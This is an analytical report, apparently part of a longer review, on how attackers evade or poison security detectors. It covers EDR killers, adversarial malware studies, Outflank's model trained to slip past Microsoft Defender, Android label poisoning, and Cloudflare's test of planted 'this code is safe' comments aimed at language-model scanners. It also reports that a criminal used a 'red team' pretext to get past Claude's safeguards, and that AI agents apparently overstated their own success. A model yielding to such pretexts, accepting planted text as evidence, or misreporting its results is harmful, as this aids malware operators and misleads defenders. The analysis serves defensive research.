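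The agents first reported a high failure rate, but after several rounds they claimed that the modules got past the EDR products almost every time. Sophos found that the recorded test output did not necessarily support this claim, and says the reason is unclear. The agents may have counted any file that ran without a visible warning as a success, even though a product can let a file run and still send an alert to its maker. Sophos found the lab through such alerts. Or the agents may have overstated their progress, as AI agents sometimes do when they grade their own work. Sophos has an interest in the answer because it sells one of the products the agents claimed to have beaten.

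The lab is strong evidence of a sustained attempt, but only weak evidence that the attempt succeeded. Sophos links the operator to later ransomware attacks and data theft, so the work was not research. However, Sophos hasn't published a case in which a victim's protection missed one of the modules but would have stopped the same file without the disguise.

The attacker called the project a "red team" framework, as if it were for authorised testing. Sophos thinks the label was probably meant to get around Claude's safeguards against writing malware. A Sophos researcher says in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) that attackers had used the same pretext in several cases over the past year, and that Sophos had contacted Anthropic about it.

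### Switching the protection off

Ransomware gangs put more effort into disabling endpoint protection than into deceiving it. ESET tracks almost 90 tools for disabling it, called EDR killers, that criminals have used in real attacks, and says basically every ransomware gang uses them. ESET sells endpoint protection, and its count doesn't measure what share of attacks involve these tools. Still, the variety is hard to explain unless many criminals find them useful.

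More than half of the tools, 54, install a genuine but flawed driver, a piece of software with deep access to the operating system, and use its flaw to shut down the security product. Another seven are simple scripts, and 15 are freely available programs, mostly designed to remove hidden malware. A smaller but growing group cuts the product's connection to its vendor or makes it freeze, without shutting it down. ESET knows of no public code behind 24 of the driver-based tools, so the other 30 presumably build on published demonstrations. Ransomware attackers most commonly copy such a demonstration and change minor details.

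The prices that Trend Micro and ESET report show how little an attacker has to spend.

| What the attacker gets | Price |
|---|---|
| One scan on Scan4You | $0.15 |
| 100,000 scans on Scan4You in a month | $30 |
| EDR killer adapted from public code | The attacker's own time |
| EDR killer from a criminal seller | Hundreds to thousands of dollars |
| Ransomware and support from a gang | A monthly fee, or typically 5–20% of the ransom |

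In the last arrangement, the gang's *operators* write the ransomware and *affiliates* break into companies and run it. Suppose a victim would pay $500,000 and the affiliate keeps 80%, or $400,000. A $2,000 EDR killer is worth buying if it raises the chance of payment by more than 0.5 percentage points. If the affiliate can use it against ten such victims, the threshold falls to 0.05 points.

Deceiving the security product would be harder than disabling it, mainly because ransomware has to alter many files quickly, and behavioural detection can notice that however well the attacker has disguised the program. Gangs also release new versions often and would have to disguise and test each one. An EDR killer disables the signatures, the static model and the behavioural monitoring together, and it also works with the next version of the ransomware. The attacker only needs the product disabled for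 long enough to encrypt the files. ESET accordingly finds little sophisticated disguise in the ransomware itself.

An EDR killer that works against many products saves attackers even more work. ESET's *Killing me gently* describes how the operators of a gang called The Gentlemen develop a set of EDR killers and give it to their affiliates. The main tool in the set, GentleKiller, has at least eight variants. Infosecurity Magazine's *GentleKiller Framework Disables Victims' Security Software* reports that it targets more than 400 processes belonging to roughly 48 security products. To fool the detectors of 48 products instead, attackers would have to test against all of them and retest whenever one changed. Earlier in 2026, ESET knew of only one gang, the defunct RansomHub, that had supplied its affiliates with its own EDR killer, so gangs may increasingly be providing such tools.

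An attacker needs high privileges on the victim's computer before using a killer, so the tool can't help a phisher get past an email filter or hide the initial break-in. Killers can also fail. A gang called Warlock routinely brings several to each victim, sometimes dozens, and tries them until one works. This is an easy way to deal with not knowing which will work, but it gives the defender several chances to notice the attack.

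An EDR killer is itself malware that the security product can recognise, so attackers still disguise it. ESET finds that they have moved their most sophisticated disguises to these programs, and some sellers of EDR killers use the same commercial packers as other malware authors. The attacker may therefore still have to get one small file past a learned model, but if that works, the model never checks the ransomware.

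### Attackers test the product

None of these customers and builders needed to know how a detector produced its verdict. Scan4You reported which engines flagged a file, and the customer could then change the disguise, whether the detection came from a stored signature, a hand-written rule or a trained model. Sophos' lab worked the same way against complete products. An EDR killer doesn't depend on a verdict, because it targets the product's processes.

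Attacks that work like adversarial examples could be common despite the lack of adversarial examples in the incident record. Researchers usually start from a model and calculate a change that lowers its score. A criminal who keeps altering a file until no product flags it may end up with much the same thing, a file that a learned model misjudges, without using an optimisation algorithm or thinking about machine learning at all.

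It also weakens the claim that attackers target AI. The records show that criminals paid to defeat security products, many of which contained learned models, but not how often the model was the part that blocked them. To find out, a vendor would need the files that one attacker tested, in order, and the reason its product flagged each one. Sophos may have some of this data for its lab, since the files came through its own software, but its published account doesn't break detections down by component.

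Planted text is the exception, because its author must expect a language model to read the file.

### Whether automation makes tailored attacks cheap

The argument that attackers prefer simple methods depends on elaborate methods being expensive, and AI agents could make them cheaper. If an agent can read an article, build what it describes and test it overnight, an attacker could afford a disguise tailored to one company's detector. One tailored phishing attack needed more than 20 campaigns to become more cost-effective than a cheap trick. At a tenth of the cost, it would need more than two.

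Some evidence suggests that costs are falling. Sophos' lab did in days what it estimates would have taken a person weeks, using a model that Anthropic has since replaced with more capable ones. ESET says the number of different EDR killers is growing quickly and strongly suspects that AI helped to write some of them. One of Warlock's EDR killers prints a list of "possible fixes", which is typical of generated code, and tries one commonly abused driver after another until something responds. ESET acknowledges that no reliable test can distinguish AI-generated code from a person's. It also reports that The Gentlemen often adopt newly published driver attacks within days, though that speed may not come from AI. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD*, a profile of the same gang, says the gang's leaked chats suggest it may use AI, particularly the Chinese model DeepSeek, but do not make clear what for.

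Criminals are divided over AI. Sophos found underground forums with sections on prompts and ways around models' safeguards, and a known recruiter advertising for a prompt engineer. An advertisement for a packer called PolyEngine mentioned Claude Code. Other forum members dismissed AI and recommended human skill instead, or worried that AI would take their work as malware developers. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate what AI adds, and a forum post doesn't show what its author uses in private. The worry about lost work is perhaps more informative, since it makes sense only if people expect AI to do the job more cheaply.

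The strongest evidence against a change in methods is how attackers have used the savings from automation so far. The agents in Sophos' lab took techniques from published research and tested them against widely sold products. A disguise that worked there could have been used against any company running the same software, so the attack was elaborate but not tailored to a victim. Warlock apparently used AI to produce another EDR killer, which was already the cheap option. Automation lowers the price of crypting and disabling protection as well as of deceiving a model, so an attacker switches to the elaborate method only if it becomes cheaper relative to the others or starts to work much better.

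Twelve agents working through 70 techniques looks like the kind of effort that criminals were predicted to avoid. The agents may have reduced the work and expense enough that the attacker was still economising. But that explanation makes the prediction harder to test, because any elaborate attack can be explained the same way afterwards. A fair test needs the attacker's actual costs, including the hours people spent reviewing results, and Sophos hasn't published them.

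Testing has also become harder to hide. Both Scan4You and the lab exposed themselves by using live security products, and an agent that runs thousands of tests against a connected product sends the vendor more evidence than a person who runs ten. An attacker can disconnect the product, but then loses the part of the verdict that comes from the vendor's servers. This gives vendors a reason to keep part of the detector on their own servers, where an attacker has to reveal a file to test it.

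## Experiments on what evasion and poisoning cost and achieve

Experiments compare the same malicious item with and without the manipulation, which most incident reports do not. They are therefore the best source for *p*₀ and *p*₁, the shares of items that pass a tool without and with the manipulation. They are a poorer source for *c*, the attacker's cost, because researchers usually count queries or computing time and leave out their own labour. Many experiments also attack free classifiers that no company depends on, and a method that works there may fail against a commercial product.

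### Experiments before 2025

In 2008 a group that included several of Huang's later co-authors simulated the poisoning attack that uses emails stuffed with ordinary words on SpamBayes. They found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training mail could make the filter useless. The group also tested a defence that measures how each new email changes the filter's accuracy and rejects the harmful ones. It worked against this attack, but not against a narrower one meant to block one particular message.

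To supply 1 per cent of the training mail for a personal filter that learns from 10,000 emails, an attacker needs 100. If a mail service learned from 10 billion, the attacker would need 100 million, all labelled the way the attack requires. That may be why Bursztein traced the attempts on Gmail to some of the most advanced spam groups.

In 2019 researchers got past two commercial products. Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, found that Cylance's malware classifier was unusually lenient towards programs resembling a particular video game. Adding text from the game to malware got most of the files the company tried past the classifier. Nearly all the work was in finding the weakness, which could then be used on other files with almost no effort until Cylance changed the product. Two researchers attacked Proofpoint's email filter after noticing that it wrote its scores into email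 headers. They trained a substitute model on the scores they collected and used it to find wording that the real filter rated as safer.

Kaspersky's team also used a substitute model when it attacked its own classifier in 2021, but the team already knew the classifier's features, which a criminal would first have to work out.

A phishing-evasion contest from the same year is the best evidence on how much labour evasion takes. Entrants altered phishing pages to get past machine-learning detectors whose workings they couldn't see, and they ranked higher if they used fewer queries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team of two used 320 queries over 42 days, while another entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished in 12 days.

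Measured by number of queries, as is usual, the winners were almost twice as efficient. But they may have put in as many as 84 days of work between them, against 12 for the lone entrant, though these are elapsed days and the true numbers are probably lower. At Scan4You's highest price of 15 cents a scan, the lone entrant's 288 extra queries would have cost $43.20, less than a day's pay for most people with the skill to do this. A paper that reports only queries can therefore rank attacks by cost in the wrong order.

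All of these products and models are now years out of date.

### Altered malware and a public classifier

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment on malware. It uses EMBER, a public classifier from 2018 that scores Windows programs on features such as their size, the system functions they use and the text they contain. Košťál and Jureček started with two sets of real malware, 44,607 files sorted by family and 34,327 sorted by type, and ran them through five research programs that automate evasion, one of them in two configurations. Each program changes a file in a way that shouldn't affect what the malware does, such as adding harmless content, then checks the classifier's verdict and tries again. For each file, the researchers kept the version with the lowest EMBER score, preferring versions that had not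 grown too much.

Of the files that EMBER had originally detected, 98.35% in the family set and 92.20% in the type set evaded it after being altered. These published headline figures exclude the files that EMBER had missed before alteration.

| Set of malware | Passed EMBER unaltered (*p*₀) | Passed EMBER after changes (*p*₁) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by family | 57.9% | 92.5% | 34.6 points |
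| Sorted by type | 26.2% | 93.5% | 67.3 points |

The family set has the more impressive headline figure but only half the gain, because 58% of its files got past EMBER unmodified. Some changes also backfired. In the family set, EMBER detected 3,001 modified files whose originals it had missed. One program, which was aimed at a different classifier, produced all but one of them.

The cost in money was probably low, because the programs ran on the processors of a single large university server and most are free to download. Košťál and Jureček give no running times, because other people were using the same machine. They do describe the labour of working with programs that depended on outdated software and often froze. One program returned the same output for different inputs more than 2,000 times. Another made the files in the type set over ten times larger on average, which would make them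 harder to send by email.

They also did not check whether the altered files still worked. The programs are supposed to preserve what the malware does but sometimes break it, and a file that evades every detector is useless to a criminal if it crashes.

### From a public classifier to a commercial product

The same experiment suggests that success against EMBER transfers poorly to other detectors. EMBER2024, a newer public classifier, detected 97.6% of the unaltered family set, compared with 42.1% for EMBER, and every evasion program that Košťál and Jureček tried had difficulty evading it. They also submitted files to VirusTotal, which then had 70 antivirus engines, and some of these were easy to fool. Of ten products that a testing laboratory had rated highly, most resisted well and a few did not. The programs aimed at EMBER did worse against commercial products than those aimed at other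 targets.

In an earlier test of AMG, one of the five programs, the trained version got 53.84% of files past EMBER but on average only 2.31% past the commercial engines on VirusTotal. A version that chose its changes at random got 11.65% past the same engines. The trained version had apparently learned weaknesses specific to EMBER.

MalwareTotal, another of the five, is the main counterexample. Its developers reported that it got 92.63% of files past one commercial product and 98.52% past another, about as well as it did against EMBER. Košťál and Jureček's weaker results mostly come from files tuned against a public classifier and then submitted to products the programs had never tested against. Criminals can test against the product itself, as Scan4You's customers and the operator of the lab that Sophos found both did, so results on how attacks transfer are a poor guide to what a criminal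 with a copy of the product can achieve.

A file that passes on VirusTotal can also still be detected on a customer's computer, because vendors may run their engines on VirusTotal with different settings from those their customers use. For instance, they may turn off the part of the product that sends a program to the vendor's servers and analyzes it as it runs.

### A model trained against Microsoft Defender

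Outflank's *Training Specialist Models* (2025) describes an attack developed against a commercial product from the start. Outflank, which sells tools for authorised attack simulations, trained a small language model called Dante-7B to write programs that start an attacker's remote-control software. An automated system ran each program first on an unprotected computer, to see whether it worked, and then on one with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. The model earned a higher reward for working programs that set off fewer and less serious alerts. It trained this way on 455 tasks, with seven attempts at each. Outflank left the few existing examples that evaded Defender out of the training material.

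Just over 8% of the finished model's programs worked and triggered no alert. The general models that Outflank tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, did worse. Those models are now old, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

An 8% success rate can be useful to an attacker who can test in private, because only one program needs to pass. Writing each program costs a fraction of a cent, and testing it takes several minutes. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 49% chance of at least one success. Outflank found that making eight attempts at each task improved the results substantially.

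The training took 69 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. In *Training Specialist Models*, the slides of a talk about the project, Avery (2025) puts the cost at $250 for the first stage and $1,100 for the second. Windows Central (2025) reports that Avery spent about three months on the work and $1,500 to $1,600 on training. If a specialist's time is worth $10,000 a month (an invented figure), the labour cost about 20 times as much as the computing.

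That makes *c* roughly $31,500, which is a lot for a single attack but much less per attack if the model keeps producing programs that pass. The model may be the kind of tool that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos considered the expensive part of an attack, since Outflank varied its tasks so that the model wouldn't settle on one solution. The number of campaigns before the defender adapts, *k*, depends on whether the programs share a feature that Microsoft could recognise, which can't be determined from a success rate measured at one point in time. Outflank has also released the model publicly, so Microsoft can generate as many examples as it likes.

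The test is closer to a real attack than the EMBER experiments, but it covers only the first step. An intruder whose program starts without an alert still has to explore the network and steal or encrypt data, and the product may detect any of these actions.

Evidence since then suggests that attackers no longer need to train a model of their own. The lab that Sophos found in May 2026 used a commercial model, although the lab's claims of success are doubtful. SpecterOps, whose articles that lab's agents were reading, says in *Accelerating EDR Evasion with LLM-Driven Analysis* (2026) that language models can now reverse-engineer and evade the five endpoint products it meets most often. It says the software needed to work out all of a product's local detections, the ones that run on the customer's computer, is surprisingly simple. SpecterOps sells attack simulations, so it has some interest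 in this conclusion. Its claim also leaves out checks that run on the vendor's servers.

### Poisoning with mislabelled malware

Košťál and Jureček also used their altered files in a poisoning experiment. For each set of malware, they trained 99 new classifiers of the same design as EMBER, mixing altered malware into the training data. Across these classifiers, the altered files made up 0.1% to 20% of the data, and the share mislabelled as harmless ranged from 0% to 100%.

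Without poisoning, 26.1% of altered malware evaded the classifier trained on the family set. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training data and all had the wrong label, 92.8% evaded it. On ordinary files, the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, stayed at 0.996, so a company that tested a new model only on ordinary files would not notice the poisoning. Bursztein's safeguard of also testing each new model on a fixed set of known attacks might help, but only if that set included malware altered in similar ways.

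The wrong labels caused the damage. When no more than 10% of the altered files were mislabeled, adding them generally made the classifier better at detecting altered malware. At 20%, the harm began in the family set, but the classifier still improved in the more varied type set.

An attacker who releases altered malware to poison a classifier therefore depends on the defender mislabelling the files. A company that labels files by checking them with several leading antivirus products would probably label most of these correctly, because most of those products resisted them, and the attacker would have supplied it with useful training data. The attack becomes realistic against a company that labels files with a single weak classifier or treats any unflagged file as harmless.

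The 92.8% also comes from a narrow classifier. It detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other set, and Košťál and Jureček think it overfit to its 17 malware families. The classifier trained on the type set generalized better, but 72.9% of altered malware evaded it before any poisoning, so an attacker had much less to gain from poisoning it.

### Making a classifier reject a legitimate app

Poisoning can also produce false alarms. *Trust Under Siege*, a 2026 paper by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, describes an attack on Android malware classifiers called AndroVenom. People who train these classifiers often take a shortcut and label an app as malware if enough engines on VirusTotal flag it. AndroVenom exploits this by placing a tiny piece of known malware inside a legitimate app, in a spot where it does nothing. Antivirus engines recognise the piece and flag the app, but the features that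 a new classifier learns from don't change, so it learns that an app with ordinary features is malware.

The researchers uploaded 160 such apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 engines out of 62. They then submitted 20,284 apps that they had repackaged in the same way but without the malware, and no engine flagged any of them. This control is unusually good evidence of an effect, because it rules out the repackaging as the cause. Every app that they managed to install on test devices also triggered at least one of nine Android security products. (The paper gives the average detection rate there as 2%, which is impossible if at least one product in nine flagged each app. It probably means two products.)

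In 2013, crafted files led Microsoft to quarantine printer software, and Batchelder and Jia analysed them that year. Lan and colleagues believe they are the first to identify and analyse attacks that make antivirus engines flag legitimate software, but the 2013 files did much the same. Lan and colleagues' new contribution is to trace the false labels into the training of a machine-learning classifier.

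The researchers simulated that part to avoid contaminating data that other people use. They trained classifiers on about 32,000 apps and relabelled some harmless ones as malware. When the relabelled apps made up 1% of the training data, the best classifier's detection rate fell from 96.5% to 96.0%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless apps. A neural network's detection rate fell by two percentage points at that threshold and by about 12 at one ten times as strict, though its results at the stricter threshold varied widely between repetitions. The paper's claim that 1% is enough to cause "Denial-of-Service" therefore holds, at most, for the weaker classifiers.

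The targeted version is more worrying. The researchers added five slightly different copies of TikTok, all labelled as malware, or 0.015% of the training data. At the looser threshold, four of the five classifiers then classified the real TikTok as malware in every repetition, and the fifth did so 80% of the time. The classifiers' detection of actual malware barely changed. At the stricter threshold, the attack's success rate ranged from zero for two classifiers to 90% for another.

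Five uploads cost almost nothing, so someone who wanted to hurt a competitor could profit even from a small chance of success. A real attack would be harder in several ways, though:

- The researchers changed only the numbers that represented the copies of TikTok, and didn't build the copies or get engines to flag them.
- The copies would have to end up in the training data of a company whose verdicts matter, which the attacker can't arrange.
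- A company can put well-known apps on a list of trusted software, using the developer's digital signature. Lan and colleagues accept that this would protect some legitimate apps.

A small developer's app would be an easier victim than TikTok, because few companies would have it on such a list and fewer people would complain. To remove the false labels, the researchers tried a published defence that discards training files whose labels disagree with those of similar files. It failed to stop many of the targeted attacks, because the copies resemble one another and their labels agree. On clean data, it also cut one classifier's detection rate from 67% to 19% at the stricter threshold.

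### Planted comments and seven language models

Cloudflare's experiment began with the script full of notices to AI that its threat team had found in March 2026. According to Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), the team took 100 scripts that the company had already blocked as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing and a third for relaying traffic. At random points in each script, they inserted between one and 1,000 comments claiming that the code was safe, then asked seven language models for a verdict. Three were "frontier" models, the most capable that their makers offered, and four were cheaper and faster. Cloudflare doesn't name the models.

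The percentages are the share of scripts that each model called malicious.

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

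The first of the cheaper models lost 23 points when the comments were added, and Cloudflare calls it the most vulnerable. But it had been the best detector by a wide margin, and the loss only brought it down to the level of the others. The third cheaper model lost a few points, and the rest did as well or better with the comments. Averaged over all seven models, 20 comments made almost no difference and 1,000 helped the defender.

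These figures fit into the inequality *k* · *N* · *v* · (*p*₁ − *p*₀) > *c*. Suppose someone uploads 100 scripts in a single campaign, each script that passes is worth $2, and adding the comments costs $1 in total. These values are hypothetical, but the pass rates are Cloudflare's.

| Model and number of comments | Pass without comments | Pass with comments | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper 1, 20 comments | 10% | 33% | +$45 |
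| Average of all seven, 20 comments | 32% | 33% | about $0 |
| Cheaper 2, 20 comments | 35% | 25% | −$21 |
| Cheaper 2, 1,000 comments | 35% | 9% | −$53 |
| All models, comments over half the file | 33% | 1% | −$64 |

The comments are nearly free in every row, but the result ranges from a good profit to a loss many times larger than their price. An attacker who knows that the target uses the first model can expect to gain by adding them. One who doesn't know which model the target uses has no reason to expect a gain, which matches the prediction that cheap tricks stop being profitable when they make detection more likely. The language of the comments also affected detection, with one of the cheaper models flagging 68% of scripts that had 1,000 English comments and 82% of those that had 1,000 Russian ones.

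### File size and a misleading average

Cloudflare's summary emphasises how much of the file the comments take up. When comments made up less than 1% of a script, the average detection rate fell from 67.3% to 53.3%. When they made up more than a quarter, it rose to 98% or 99%. Cloudflare concludes that a few subtle comments work better than a large number, which expose the attacker.

Most of that pattern probably comes from script size. Twenty comments make up a smaller share of a larger script, so the group with under 1% comments contains many large scripts. Even without added comments, the models detected only 17.6% of scripts over 3 megabytes, compared with about 96% of those under 500 kilobytes. Within each size group, adding 20 comments changed detection by between -7 and +5 percentage points, and the largest fall was in a group of only three scripts. Over all 100 scripts, the changes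 cancel out. The 99% detection rate for scripts full of comments should likewise be compared with the 96% for small scripts without added comments, so the last row of the profit table is too pessimistic for the attacker.

One cheaper model's drop from 90% to 67% doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from the same 100 scripts, with and without comments.

Script size hurt detection more than any comment's wording did, as Cloudflare also concludes. Most of the large scripts contained a few malicious lines among big bundles of legitimate code. Some were too long for the models to read in full, but the models also missed malicious lines that they had been given. Before the comments were added, the best detector was the model that could read the least at once. Perhaps it did better because it had less harmless code to get through, but Cloudflare didn't test this.

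These numbers don't directly measure how much an attacker gains by padding a script with harmless code, because Cloudflare compared different scripts and didn't pad the same script to different lengths. If padding caused the whole difference, it would raise the share that passes from about 4% to 82%, far more than any comment did, and would cost almost nothing. A defender can defeat the comment trick by removing comments before the model reads a script, as Cloudflare recommends. Removing harmless code is much harder, because the defender first has to know which code is harmless.

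The experiment has other limits:

- It included no harmless scripts. A model that called everything malicious would have scored 100%, so the rise in detection under heavy commenting may have come with more false alarms on legitimate code.
- All 100 scripts were ones that Cloudflare had already caught. Those that its systems had missed might behave differently.
- The tables on comment share leave out answers that didn't follow the required format. With 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refused. A scanner that lets a script through when it gets no verdict would therefore pass more than 1%.

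### Lying to the model instead of giving it orders

Fetterman also found that planted text had an inconsistent effect. If the text itself changed the outcome in all of the 35% of runs that Talos reports for the best techniques, the gain is larger than any in Cloudflare's table. The gain is smaller by the share of runs, if any, that would have gone the attacker's way without the text.

Fetterman advises building AI tools that always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. This is a sensible defence against orders like the one in Skynet, but it offers less protection when the model accepts false evidence. *ALIBI* (2026), a study of language models that analyse malware, plants a coherent story in the malicious program. The story presents the program as a legitimate security component and gives innocent reasons for the suspicious system functions it uses. It gives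 the model no orders. The model follows its real instructions and reasons in an orderly way, but reaches the wrong conclusion.

The comments in Cloudflare's experiment were also of this kind, since they asserted that the code was safe rather than telling the model what to answer. They were generic, repeated and easy to remove. A story that explains a program's actual functions takes more work and has to fit each program, although a language model could probably write it. It would be harder to remove, because genuine programs also contain text that describes what they do. The defender's best check is to compare the story with the program's behaviour, for example by running the program in a closed environment.
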